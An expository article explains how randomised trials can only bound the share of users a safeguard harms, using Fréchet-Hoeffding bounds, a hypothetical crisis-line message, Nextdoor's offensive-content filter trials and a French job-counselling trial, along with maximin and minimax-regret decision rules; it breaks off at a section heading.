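# Bounding a safeguard's effect on individual users and deciding who should get it

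## What a safeguard trial shows and what it cannot show

A safeguard is a protective measure that a service provider can switch on for some users and not others, such as a content filter, a restricted mode or a message that points to a crisis line. Providers usually test one with a randomised trial, which the technology industry calls an A/B test, in which chance decides which users get the safeguard and the provider compares the two groups. The comparison gives the average effect but not the number of users whom the safeguard leaves worse off, because nobody ever sees the same user both with and without it. Statisticians and economists have worked out how far a trial can narrow down that number, and how a provider might decide who gets the safeguard when it knows only a range. One appealing criterion judges a safeguard by a quantile of its effects on individuals (roughly, how it affects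 users near the bad end). An important question is whether this criterion still ranks the options sensibly when the provider knows only a range.

Crisis messages are a good example of why a provider might care about a safeguard's effect on individual users. SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, makes operators refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis line or text service. From July 2027, according to a paper from the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), operators must also report how many referrals they issued in the past year. That count doesn't measure whether the message helped those users. Operators also still have to decide whether to show the message to other users, such as those who are plainly distressed but have not mentioned suicide. It might lead some of them to get help, but others might take it as a brush-off and end a conversation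 that was doing them good.

### Two outcomes per user, one of them missing

The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the usual framework for this problem in 1923, and Donald Rubin later extended it. Each user has two potential outcomes: Y1 with the safeguard and Y0 without it. Higher values are better throughout. The individual effect is Y1 − Y0. Each user either gets the safeguard or does not, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes and cannot calculate the individual effect. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, follow Paul Holland in calling this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Showing a user the message one week and withholding it the next does not solve the problem, because the first week may have changed the user.

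Random assignment makes each group a fair sample of the whole population. The results of users who got the safeguard therefore show the distribution of Y1 across that population, and the results of users who went without it show the distribution of Y0. The trial reveals these two marginal distributions but not the joint distribution, which describes how Y1 and Y0 occur together in the same people. A way of pairing the two marginals is called a coupling, and usually many couplings fit the same trial. Researchers may also record covariates, which are characteristics a user had before the trial began, such as age or past use of the service.

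### One trial, two tables

Take a hypothetical trial with invented figures. A provider tests a crisis-line message on distressed users and checks on them a week later. Without the message 70% are well; with it, 75% are. Suppose the trial is so large that these percentages are exact. With a yes-or-no outcome there are only four kinds of user: well either way, unwell either way, well only with the message (helped), and well only without it (harmed). Here is one way of dividing up 100 users in which the message harms nobody:

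| No-harm table | Well with message | Unwell with message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well without message | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Unwell without message | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

And here is another, in which it harms 25 and helps 30:

| High-harm table | Well with message | Unwell with message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well without message | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Unwell without message | 30 | 0 | 30 |
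| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The tables have the same totals in their margins (hence "marginal"), and the trial measures only those totals. In the no-harm table, the message rescues five users and changes nothing for the rest. In the high-harm table, it changes the outcome for more than half of the users.

Many other tables lie in between. If h users are harmed, then 5 + h are helped, 70 − h are well either way, and 25 − h are unwell either way. No entry can be negative, so h can be anything from 0 to 25. The general formula for the ends of such a range is called the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. If Y1 and Y0 were independent, h would be 17.5.

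Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives a starker example from online platforms. Half of users click under version A of a product, and half click under version B. Switching from A to B may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped every user who would have clicked under A from clicking and led all the others to click. The average effect is zero in both cases, and Kallus objects to calling the change harmless on that evidence.

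### When the average is enough

The average effect is 5 points in both crisis-message tables because the share of users helped minus the share harmed always equals the gap between the two percentages. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) credit this identity to Greenland and Robins (1986). A decision maker who wants as many users as possible to be well, and does not mind which ones, can therefore choose between on and off without considering the joint distribution.

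Koch and Imai write the decision maker's priorities as a loss, a number to keep low, which may depend on what would have happened under the option not taken. They prove that a trial can rank the options under every possible joint distribution of the potential outcomes only if the loss is additive, that is, a sum of terms that each involve a single potential outcome, plus perhaps a term that the decision cannot affect. With two options, every additive loss gives the same ranking as some loss that depends only on the outcome that actually happens. Comparing two averages in an A/B test is the simplest case.

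The trial does not determine the message's score if harming somebody is worse than failing to help somebody, which is one common reading of "first, do no harm". Suppose a provider counts each user harmed as heavily as w users helped, so the score is the number helped minus w times the number harmed. At w = 1 the score is 5 in both tables. At w = 2 it is 5 in the no-harm table and −20 in the high-harm table, so the trial does not show even whether the score is positive. The score in the high-harm table falls to zero at w = 1.2, where it is 30 − 30. Below that, the score is positive under every coupling, so a provider with only a mild aversion to causing harm can go ahead on the basis of the trial alone.

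People disagree about whether to weigh harm this way. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that a doctor who prescribes either of two treatments that do equally well on average has met the accepted standard of care, even though some patients may die on one who would have lived on the other. They instead define harm as giving a patient the treatment with worse expected results for people with the same known characteristics, which is a kind of harm a trial can detect.

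This seems right about blame, but less convincing as a reason for not wanting to know. In the high-harm table, every user would be well under one option or the other, so a provider who could pick out the right users in advance could get all 100 well. In the no-harm table, targeting can get at most 75 well. Even somebody who cares only about averages would want to know which table is closer to the truth before paying for research into targeting.

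### Questions that need the joint distribution

Several quite ordinary questions have different answers in the two tables:

- How many users does the message harm? The share harmed, which the literature calls the "fraction negatively affected", is 0 in the no-harm table and 25% in the high-harm table. The share helped is 5% or 30%.
- Did the message cause a particular bad outcome? Shahn and Madigan (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, include this "probability of causation" among the quantities that need the joint distribution. Consider a user who saw the message and was unwell a week later, and who now complains. In the no-harm table that user would have been unwell anyway. In the high-harm table the user would certainly have been well without it.
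- What happens to the worst-affected? Score well as 1 and unwell as 0, line the users up by individual effect, and average over the bottom tenth. The no-harm table gives 0. The high-harm table gives −1, because every one of those users goes from well to unwell. The 10% quantile of individual effects, the value at or below which the lowest tenth of effects lie, moves from 0 to −1 as well.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) warn in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that an average can conceal a harmed subgroup. They cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary wellbeing for some and worse for others. Breaking results down by covariates is a reasonable way to look for such subgroups. But as Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, a subgroup result is still a comparison of two averages, only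 over fewer people. It doesn't show which of the users who did badly would have done well under the other option.

Kallus proves that a trial can determine the exact share of users harmed only when, for almost every combination of covariates, either the outcome with the message or the outcome without it is certain. For example, if users of some kind never get well without the message, the message cannot harm them. Covariates rarely predict outcomes that well.

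### Why a larger trial does not help

The uncertainty about the average effect is sampling error, which shrinks as users are added. With 1,000 users in each arm of the hypothetical trial, a 95% confidence interval for the average effect would run from about 1 to 9 points. With 100,000 in each arm, it would run from about 4.6 to 5.4, and with even more users it would approach 5. The larger trial would also estimate the ends of the range for the share harmed, 0 and 25%, more precisely, but the share could still lie anywhere between them. The share harmed is partially identified, which means that unlimited data would narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

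Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, takes the distinction from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced the term "identification" in 1949. Koopmans proposed imagining that the researcher knows the distribution behind the data perfectly, and asking what would still be unknown. More data of the same kind reduces sampling error, but learning what would still be unknown requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

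A real trial usually has both problems. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited visitors to the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline who had severe suicidal thoughts and little inclination to get in touch. One group read a short message tailored to their reason for holding back, and the other read a general advisory text. Among those who finished, 33.1% used the direct link to the helpline after the tailored message and 35.7% after the general text. Only 772 of the 1,222 people who started the trial finished it, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The tailored message could have reduced clicks considerably or increased them modestly, and a bigger trial with fewer dropouts would help narrow that range.

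Even if the click rates of 35.7% after the general text and 33.1% after the tailored message are exact, they don't show how many people the tailored message put off or encouraged. It may have put off 2.6% of respondents and encouraged nobody. Or it may have put off the entire 35.7% who would have clicked after the general text and won over a different 33.1%, which is implausible but not excluded by the trial. The trial also measured only clicks. The helpline is anonymous, so the researchers could not track who called later, though the group with the tailored message did rate themselves as more likely to call.

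### Choosing when only a range is known

Economists also separate the two problems when they study decisions. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) uses "uncertainty" for decisions where sampling error is the only obstacle and "ambiguity" for those where the data only partially identify a quantity. Under ambiguity, there may be no option that is best in every situation consistent with the data, and the decision maker then needs a rule for choosing.

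Suppose the provider in the hypothetical trial counts each user harmed as heavily as 1.3 users helped. Leaving the message off scores 0. Switching it on scores 5 if the no-harm table is true, and 30 − 1.3 × 25 = −2.5 if the high-harm table is true. Every other table consistent with the trial's results gives a score in between.

| Decision | Score if no-harm table is true | Score if high-harm table is true | Worst score | Largest regret |
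|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message on | 5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Message off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Under maximin, a provider chooses the decision whose worst possible result is best. Here that means leaving the message off, because its worst result is 0, compared with −2.5 for switching it on. Regret is what a decision loses compared with the best decision given the true state of affairs. If the no-harm table is true, leaving the message off has a regret of 5, the benefit forgone. If the high-harm table is true, switching it on has a regret of 2.5. Under minimax regret, a provider chooses the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here means switching the message on.

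The two rules disagree because maximin ignores forgone benefits. At w = 2, however, the largest regret from switching the message on rises to 20, and both rules favour leaving it off. Opocher suggests thinking of regret as the compensation a policymaker would owe if it had to make good every wrong assignment. Minimax regret minimises the largest possible compensation. If the provider may also show the message to a random fraction of users, the largest regret can be reduced further. At w = 1.3, showing it to two thirds of them lowers the largest regret to about 1.7.

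Both rules depend on extreme cases, and Opocher reports a standing complaint that the worst case in such calculations is often implausible. The complaint fairly applies to the high-harm table, which assumes that no distressed user in the trial would have been unwell both with and without the message. That is hard to believe of people in a crisis. Sarvet and Stensrud add that minimising regret departs from classical decision theory, which attaches probabilities to the possible states and maximises the expected result. If the two tables are the only possibilities and w = 1.3, the classical approach favours switching the message on whenever the provider gives the high-harm table a probability below two thirds. But the provider would have to get that probability from another source, because the trial could not supply it however large it was.

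## An offensive-content filter tested on 200,000 users: bounds for yes-or-no outcomes

The crisis-message trial was invented, and published trials of real safeguards are scarce. According to Grüning and Katsaros (2026), most public evidence on such features comes from company blog posts and press interviews with few experimental details. Their paper, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, reports two randomised trials, each with 100,000 users, of a filter on Nextdoor, a social network where people join under their real names and home addresses and talk to their neighbours. The filter reduced how much offensive content users saw, but had no detectable effect on how often they visited, how much they read or how much they posted. Kallus's objection to calling a change harmless because its average effect is zero applies here too, so these results don't show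 that the filter harmed nobody.

### The filter and the two trials

Nextdoor aimed the filter at content that comes close to breaking its rules without clearly doing so. Platforms have mixed incentives about such content. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that engagement rises as a post gets closer to breaking the rules, wherever the platform sets them, even when users say afterwards that they disliked the post.

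The first trial began in the United States in August 2022 and covered comments under posts. The filter hid a comment if at least one member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a Nextdoor model put the chance that moderators would vote to remove it above a threshold. When members opened a thread containing such a comment, the trial randomly assigned them to get the filter or not. Members who got it could switch it off for any post, but did so fewer than 1% of the times they saw the switch. The researchers compared 50,000 members from each group over the 30 days before and the 30 days after. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12%, probably because the filter could hide a comment only after somebody had reported it, and by then many people had read it.

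The second trial, which began in November 2023, used Google's Perspective software instead of reports to identify offensive content. The software scored posts and comments for toxicity almost as soon as members wrote them, and the filter hid from the newsfeed anything that scored at least 0.70 out of 1. It also suppressed notifications about such posts. The trial included English-language members in the US, Canada, the UK and Australia, again with 50,000 in each group, and followed them for 60 days. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

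| Average per user after enrolment | Trial 1, no filter | Trial 1, filter | Trial 2, no filter | Trial 2, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts viewed | – | – | 0.085 | 0.004 |
| Offensive comments viewed | 2.354 | 2.070 | 0.237 | 0.071 |
| Visits | 24.99 | 25.27 | 12.23 | 11.99 |
| Posts written | 0.118 | 0.114 | 0.091 | 0.109 |
| Comments written | 0.697 | 0.692 | 0.467 | 0.354 |
| Offensive comments written | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

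The averages appear to be totals for the whole period, since 25 visits is plausible for a month but not for a day. The first trial defines "offensive" by members' reports and the second by software scores, so those rows are not comparable between trials.

Some of the gaps in the table existed before users got the filter. In the second trial, users with the filter wrote 0.354 comments each and users without it wrote 0.467, but the same groups had written 0.358 and 0.462 before the trial. Grüning and Katsaros therefore tested whether each measure changed more in one group than in the other. Apart from views of offensive content, only one of 24 measures did, the average toxicity of the comments people saw, which fell by 4.8% with the filter and 2.6% without it.

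The null result is firmer for visits than for offensive comments. Based on the averages and standard deviations from the first trial, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on visits runs from roughly 1% fewer to 3% more. The interval for offensive comments written is much wider, from about 25% fewer to 40% more, because very few users write any. The trial could therefore easily have missed a fairly large change in the behaviour that platforms most want to change.

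Grüning and Katsaros suggest that the filter changed so little because it worked silently. They cite a study of Facebook in which deleting a comment and notifying its author made the author less likely to post similar ones, while hiding comments had no significant effect. The comparison is loose, because the Facebook study followed people whose comments the platform had acted on, whereas Nextdoor randomised readers. The filter hid other people's offensive comments from a member, but it did not affect how visible that member's own comments were to others. The trials therefore don't measure how hiding comments affects the people who wrote them, and the share harmed, as calculated below, leaves out those people's losses.

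The comparison also relies on Kallus's explicit assumption that one user's assignment does not affect another user's outcome. This is doubtful among neighbours who argue in the same threads. If the filter stopped one member from replying angrily, members without the filter would also have a calmer thread, and the measured difference between the two groups would be too small.

### Deriving the range

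Take any outcome on which each user does either well or badly. Let p0 be the share who do well without the safeguard, p1 the share who do well with it, and h the share harmed. Because the trial fixes the totals, h determines the other three entries in the table:

| | Well with safeguard | Badly with safeguard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well without safeguard | p0 − h | h | p0 |
| Badly without safeguard | p1 − p0 + h | 1 − p1 − h | 1 − p0 |
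| Total | p1 | 1 − p1 | 1 |

No entry can be negative. The top row therefore requires h to be at least 0 and at most p0, and the bottom row requires it to be at least p0 − p1 and at most 1 − p1. Together these conditions give the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds for the share harmed:

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

The upper limit holds because anyone the safeguard harms is in both the group that would do well without it and the group that would do badly with it, so the share harmed cannot exceed the smaller of the two. The lower limit comes from comparing how many people do well with and without the safeguard. If fewer do well with it, it must have harmed at least enough people to account for the difference.

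The share helped is the bottom-left entry, p1 − p0 + h. Adding p1 − p0 to both limits gives its range, which Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials*, take as their starting point:

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

In the crisis-message example, p0 was 70% and p1 was 75%, so the formulas give 0% to 25% harmed and 5% to 30% helped, matching the two tables.

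Every value of h between the limits fills the table with valid entries, so some possible population would produce it, and the trial's totals alone can't justify a narrower range. Statisticians call such bounds sharp, but sharp bounds can still be a poor guide to what is likely. In *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) note that the share harmed reaches its upper limit only if nobody does well under both conditions or nobody does badly under both, which they regard as extreme. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (2026), a paper on auditing models of patients, makes the more general point that an upper limit is the worst figure compatible with the data and is not evidence that so much harm occurs.

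Wu and colleagues also identify a weakness in the lower limit. It is zero whenever users do at least as well on average with the safeguard as without it, which is when a provider is likely to consider using it. The bounds therefore can't show that such a safeguard harms anyone, although they may show that it harms at most a few people.

The bounds here require random assignment. *Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) shows that the general bounds reduce to the classical ones when assignment is independent of both potential outcomes. If Nextdoor had compared members who kept the filter on with members who switched it off, the rates in those groups would not have been p0 and p1, because the second group might have behaved differently regardless of the filter.

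### Hoeffding and Fréchet

The formula is a special case of a rule about any two events. If one has probability a and the other has probability b, the probability that both happen is at least max(0, a + b − 1) and at most min(a, b). Setting a = p0 and b = 1 − p1 gives the range for the share harmed. George Boole published the essentials of the rule in 1854.

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding reached the bounds through his doctoral research on correlation at the University of Berlin, which he published in German in 1940. According to a biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he studied which properties of the relation between two variables stay the same when the variables are rescaled without changing the order of their values. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet published a paper on the problem in 1951, about tables with fixed margins. *Bivariate Distributions with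 Given Marginals* (Whitt, 1976) credits both men with introducing the two extreme joint distributions. One pairs high values of the first variable with high values of the second as far as possible, and the other pairs high values with low ones. With yes-or-no outcomes, the first distribution is the table with the least harm and the second is the table with the most.

Much later, researchers began using the formula to bound the share of people harmed in medical trials. Wu and colleagues credit Gadbury and colleagues (2004) with deriving the bounds for trials without covariates. They credit Zhang and colleagues (2013) with tightening the bounds by applying the formula separately to people with different characteristics. Kallus later used this approach to study French job counselling.

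### What the range looks like on Nextdoor

Grüning and Katsaros publish averages for each group but not the share of users who did a particular thing, which the formula requires. For offensive comments, the averages still set a limit. If users wrote an average of 0.012 offensive comments each, at most 1.2% of them can have written any, and fewer if some wrote several. A user counts as doing well if they wrote none during the month, so at most 1.2% did badly without the filter and at most 1.3% did badly with it. The filter therefore led at most 1.3% of users to write an offensive comment when they otherwise would have written none, and stopped at most 1.2% from writing any. Sampling error could add a few tenths of a percentage point to either figure.

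For more common behaviour, we have to make up part of the data. In the month before the first trial, 43.5% of its users visited on more than ten days, and 18.2% wrote at least one post or comment. Suppose, for illustration, that these percentages were the same in both groups during the trial, and that a platform counts each behaviour as a good outcome.

| What counts as doing well | Without safeguard | With safeguard | Share harmed | Share helped |
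|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking (Kallus's example) | 50% | 50% | 0 to 50% | 0 to 50% |
| Visiting on more than ten days (illustration) | 43.5% | 43.5% | 0 to 43.5% | 0 to 43.5% |
| Writing anything (illustration) | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0 to 18.2% | 0 to 18.2% |
| Writing no offensive comments (first trial) | at least 98.8% | at least 98.7% | at most 1.3% | at most 1.2% |

The average effect is zero in the first three rows, but the ranges differ greatly. The width of the range always equals the smallest of p0, 1 − p0, p1 and 1 − p1, so it cannot exceed 50%. It reaches 50% only when exactly half of the users in each group do well. In that case, the share harmed would be 25% if the two outcomes were independent, though Ciocănea-Teodorescu and colleagues think independence would almost always be unrealistic.

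In *Individual Treatment Effect*, Zhang and Richardson (2025) work out what such ranges imply for predictions about one person. If between 5% and 95% of people do well in each group, the only prediction guaranteed to be right for 95% of people is that the treatment will help, harm or do nothing, which covers every possibility. But if the shares with the rarer outcome in the two groups add up to less than 5%, at least 95% of people must be unaffected. On Nextdoor, these shares add up to at most 2.5% for offensive comments, so for at least 97.5% of users, the filter made no difference to whether they wrote one.

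They illustrate this with a simulated trial of 50,000 people, in which a treatment cures 3%, hurts 1% and does nothing for the rest. The recovery rate is 1.04% without the treatment and 3.03% with it. The average effect is clearly above zero, though "no effect" is the right prediction for 96% of people. The formula limits the share harmed to at most 1.04%, close to the true figure of 1%. The upper limit can therefore be realistic, at least when few people would do well without the treatment.

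Serious misbehaviour is uncommon on Nextdoor, where reports of harmful content amount to 0.29% of all content, according to the company's *2023 Transparency Report* (2024). But even a narrow range with an upper limit of 1.3% allows for up to 13,000 in every million users, which would be alarming if the outcome were as serious as those that prompted ChatGPT's protections for teenagers.

The choice of outcome also affects the range. Grüning and Katsaros acknowledge that neither trial measured wellbeing or what users thought of their neighbours. If half of the users in each group had said they felt at home in their neighbourhood, the share harmed on that outcome could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Turning visits into a yes-or-no outcome also discards most of the information about them. A user who drops from 30 visits to 12 does not count as harmed in the table, so graded outcomes, such as test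 scores after working with an AI tutor, need different bounds.

### What the subgroup tests leave open

As in Kallus's example, the filter could have no effect on average and still affect many individuals. Zhang and Richardson connect this distinction to two null hypotheses. Neyman's is that a treatment has no effect on average, and Ronald Fisher's stricter one is that it has no effect on anybody.

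Moderation might affect different people in opposite ways. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), who ran the Facebook study, note that it may stop a conversation from derailing, or backfire if users consider it unfair. A reader's filter might likewise encourage some people to join a calmer discussion and deprive others of an argument they would have enjoyed.

Grüning and Katsaros looked for such offsetting effects by dividing the users in the first trial according to their behaviour in the previous 30 days:

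- **Visits:** 56,514 had visited on at most 10 days, 20,822 on 11 to 20 days, and 22,664 on more than 20 days.
- **Writing:** 81,769 had written nothing, and 18,231 had written at least one post or comment.
- **Exposure:** 58,866 had seen no offensive comments, and 41,134 had seen at least one.

For each grouping, the filter's effect did not differ significantly between the groups on any of the 12 measures. In the second trial, separate analyses of seven groups, using 40,000 of the users, found no change in visits or in how much people read or wrote.

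This is evidence against some simple explanations. If the filter had made frequent visitors much less active and occasional visitors much more active, the test would probably have detected the difference. It might have missed smaller differences. Even the reduction in views of offensive comments did not differ significantly between groups, which is odd, because the filter would presumably hide more from people who visit every day. The tests may not have been very sensitive. Grüning and Katsaros also mention groupings they did not try, such as how long people had been members.

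But even a perfectly sensitive test would compare only the groups' average effects. Suppose that 60% of the 18,231 users who had written something would write again in the following month if all of them had the filter, and that 60% would also do so if none of them had it. The average effect is then zero, but the filter could still stop up to 40% of the group from writing while prompting an equal number of others to write. If the same happened in every group, all the average effects would be zero and the test would find no difference between them. A paper on stroke treatment, *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke*, likewise warns that subgroup analysis may miss two equally large groups of patients who respond in opposite ways.

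In an example from Wu and colleagues, a drug helps 80% of one group and harms the remaining 20%, while in a second group it helps 60% and has no effect on the rest. The average benefit is 60 percentage points in both groups, so a test comparing the averages would find no difference. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) calls the variation that covariates explain "systematic" and the rest "idiosyncratic". A trial can estimate the systematic variation but can only put bounds on the idiosyncratic part.

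In Nextdoor's case, the best argument against widespread offsetting effects is that there was little to filter. In the second trial, 93% of the 40,000 users had seen no offensive posts or comments in the month before. Those who would also have seen none during the trial had little to gain or lose from the filter, apart from the suppressed notifications and any effects that reached them through their neighbours. Users without the filter viewed an average of 0.085 offensive posts and 0.237 offensive comments each, so at most 32% of them saw any. If the filter can affect only people who would otherwise have seen something offensive, it cannot have harmed more than 32% of users on any outcome, even one for which the formula allows 50%. If exposure during the trial was similar to the 7% recorded in the month before, the true limit is much lower.

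## French job counselling: how user characteristics narrow the bounds

On Nextdoor, most users saw nothing offensive, which limits how many of them the filter could have harmed. Other facts about users, called covariates, can also narrow the bounds on that number, as long as the provider records them before the trial begins. Kallus worked out how to use covariates this way and applied the method to a French trial of counselling for unemployed people. Like a safeguard, counselling could leave some people worse off, and an employment service can choose whom to offer it to.

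### Bounding each group before averaging

Kallus applies the yes-or-no formula separately to each group of users with the same covariates, then averages the results. Suppose two groups are of equal size. In group A, 80% of users do well without the safeguard and 60% with it. In group B, 60% do well without it and 90% with it. Overall, 70% do well without the safeguard and 75% with it, as in the crisis-message trial.

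| | Well without safeguard | Well under the policy | Share harmed | Share helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, safeguard on | 80% | 60% | 20 to 40% | 0 to 20% |
| Group B, safeguard on | 60% | 90% | 0 to 10% | 30 to 40% |
| Everyone, groups unknown | 70% | 75% | 0 to 25% | 5 to 30% |
| Everyone, groups known | 70% | 75% | 10 to 25% | 15 to 30% |
| Safeguard for group B only | 70% | 85% | 0 to 5% | 15 to 20% |

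The safeguard must harm at least 20% of group A, because the share doing well falls by 20 points. Group A makes up half of all users, so the safeguard harms at least 10% of users overall. The pooled figures don't show this because group B gains more than group A loses.

In general, the lower limit is the sum of the average losses in the groups that do worse with the safeguard, weighted by group size. It is zero if no group does worse. The upper limit for all users stays at 25% in this example because, in both groups, the share who do badly with the safeguard is smaller than the share who do well without it. It would fall if the opposite were true in one of the groups. Yan and colleagues explain that bounding each group first and then averaging never widens the range.

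Knowing the groups also allows a better policy. If only group B gets the safeguard, 85% of users do well, and the safeguard harms at most 5% of all users. Up to 15% of all users may still get the wrong option, since up to 20% of group A would do well only with the safeguard and up to 10% of group B would do well only without it. But it's also possible that nobody does, and Kallus proves that this possibility always remains when each group gets the option with the better average result.

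Kallus's condition for an exact answer is that one of the two outcomes is certain in every group. This is easier to meet when a provider compares two policies, because the condition then applies only to the groups that the policies treat differently. In the example, a policy that covers only group B leaves no uncertainty about harm in group A.

Kallus uses simulated data on seven user characteristics to show the value of characteristics that predict well. When they predict nothing, the share of users harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. As they become more predictive, the range shrinks towards a single value of 25%. Real characteristics can be much less useful. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) uses the branch and the day of the week to narrow the range for borrowers offered a structured payment plan, but the share who benefit could still be anywhere from 28% to 96%.

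### The trial of public and private counselling

In 2007, France's public employment service and its unemployment insurer each launched an intensive counselling programme for people at risk of long-term unemployment. *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers* (Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, 2014) compared the programmes in a randomised trial with 43,977 job seekers. Under the standard service, an adviser had about 120 clients and met them monthly. In both intensive programmes, advisers had at most 40 clients and met them weekly. The public programme cost about €657 per person. The insurer hired private firms to run its programme and paid them between €900 and €3,947 per person, depending on whether the person found a lasting job.

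People could turn down the intensive programmes. About 32% of those offered public counselling joined, compared with 40% for private counselling. The figures below include everyone the trial assigned to each service, so they measure the effect of offering counselling. The outcome is whether a person left the unemployment register for a job within six months.

| Change of service | Re-employed before change | Re-employed after change | Share harmed, no covariates | Lower limit with covariates |
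|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to public | 23.0% | 26.2% | 0 to 23.0% | above 0 |
| Standard to private | 23.0% | 24.8% | 0 to 23.0% | above 0 |
| Private to public | 24.8% | 26.2% | 0 to 24.8% | above 0 |

The first four columns follow from the re-employment rates that Behaghel and colleagues report, and the last comes from Kallus. The covariates included age, education, number of children, nationality, region, work experience, the wage a person wanted and why they had lost their job. Kallus describes them as somewhat uninformative, but they raised the lower limit above zero for all three changes. The confidence intervals for these limits were also entirely above zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

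Kallus estimates that changing from private to public counselling would raise re-employment by 1.22 percentage points on average (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8). However, the lower bound on the share of people harmed implies that some people who would have found a job within six months with private counselling would not have done so with public counselling. A policymaker who saw only the average might reasonably regard the change as neutral or slightly positive, and the public programme was also cheaper.

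A companion paper, *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022), used the same data to look for groups that this change would hurt on average. A group containing 56% of the job seekers had a negative average effect at 90% confidence. The share of people harmed must be smaller than 56%, because the change can harm only those who would find work with private counselling, about a quarter of the total. The 90% confidence level applies to each group size separately, not jointly to all 100 sizes that Kallus examined.

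That analysis found no significant harm when it used only four facts about each person: their age and whether they had dropped out of high school, were of African national origin, or lived in the Paris region. A lower limit of zero may therefore just mean that researchers recorded too little about people.

The trial doesn't establish why anybody would be worse off. Perhaps some people would accept private counselling but turn down the public version, and so lose intensive help if the service switched from private to public. Behaghel and colleagues found signs that private firms did less for the people with the best job prospects, which might explain some of the benefit of switching to public counselling.

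Missing data are another reason for caution. Even after a telephone survey, the researchers didn't know why 9% of the job seekers had left the register, and they treated the gaps as random. The results also depend on what counts as doing well. If jobs of at least 110 hours a month count even when the person stays on the register, 35.8% of people with the standard service found work, which raises the upper limit for a change from that service from 23.0% to 35.8%.

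### Why the bounds survive a bad model

With many covariates, few people share exactly the same combination, so Kallus has to use statistical models to predict outcomes for different kinds of people. The models will usually be wrong to some extent. A simple set of inequalities shows why this needn't invalidate the bounds. Score doing well as 1 and doing badly as 0, and let H be 1 for a user whom the safeguard harms and 0 for anybody else. Then, for every user:

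- H is at least 0 and at least Y0 − Y1.
- H is at most Y0 and at most 1 − Y1.

A harmed user has Y0 = 1 and Y1 = 0, so H, Y0 − Y1, Y0 and 1 − Y1 all equal 1. For each kind of user, the model only has to choose which lower limit and which upper limit to use. A bad model may choose looser limits than a good one, but they are still true. In the two-group example, wrongly choosing Y0 as the upper limit for group B would raise the upper limit on the share of users harmed from 10% to 60% in that group and from 25% to 50% among all users.

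The trial then provides the average of the chosen quantities, because random assignment reveals the averages of Y0 and Y1 in any group. Kallus makes the choice for each person using a model fitted to other people's data. Otherwise, the model could select people who had done badly by chance, and their bad luck would be counted as harm.

In large samples, the estimated bounds are valid even if the model is wrong about which limits are tighter and about either the outcome rates or the chances of assignment (but not both). Kallus calls this property "double validity". In a randomised trial, the researchers set the chances of assignment themselves, so the bounds are valid even if the estimated outcome rates are wrong.

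Behaghel and colleagues report that the chances of assignment in the French trial varied from place to place, with up to 85% of job seekers assigned to private counselling in some areas. Kallus treats the chances as constant in *Treatment Effect Risk*, so if job prospects also differed between those areas, the estimated effects could partly reflect differences between places. The overall distortion is probably small, since Kallus's average effect of 1.22 points is close to the 1.4 points implied by Behaghel and colleagues' figures, which correct for the varying chances. The distortion could be larger in particular groups, though, and the lower limit depends on those groups.

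Ji, Lei and Spector (2024), in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects*, extend the idea to many other quantities, including ones with graded outcomes. They use one part of the data to choose an inequality that holds for every possible pair of outcomes, and another part to measure its average. In their simulations, a wrong model made the range from this method too wide at worst, while plugging a wrong model directly into the formula for the bounds sometimes made the range too narrow. In three applications to real data, their method also gave narrower ranges than methods that don't use covariates.

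### Harms that cancel out

The share harmed compares only final outcomes, so it can miss harms that are offset by benefits. Suppose counselling teaches people to write better applications but takes up time they would have spent looking for vacancies. Someone may lose one job opportunity through the lost time and gain another through the better application. They count as unaffected, although a programme with fewer meetings might have been better for them.

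Yan and colleagues separately define the share of people a treatment harms directly and the share it harms through an intermediate step, such as a drug's toxicity. In one of their examples, the direct effect harms half of the population and helps the other half, the indirect effect does the reverse, and nobody is worse off overall.

They derive bounds for both shares and tighten them with covariates, as Kallus does. But these bounds require stronger assumptions than bounds on total harm do. A trial that randomises the drug doesn't randomise how toxic it is to each patient, so the researchers must assume that covariates account for any other differences between patients with more and less toxicity. They must also consider the outcome a patient would have if they took the drug but had the toxicity they would have had without it, which no trial can observe directly. The separate shares seem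 most useful for redesigning a treatment. Someone choosing between existing versions mainly needs to know the total harm.

### Policies with a cap on harm

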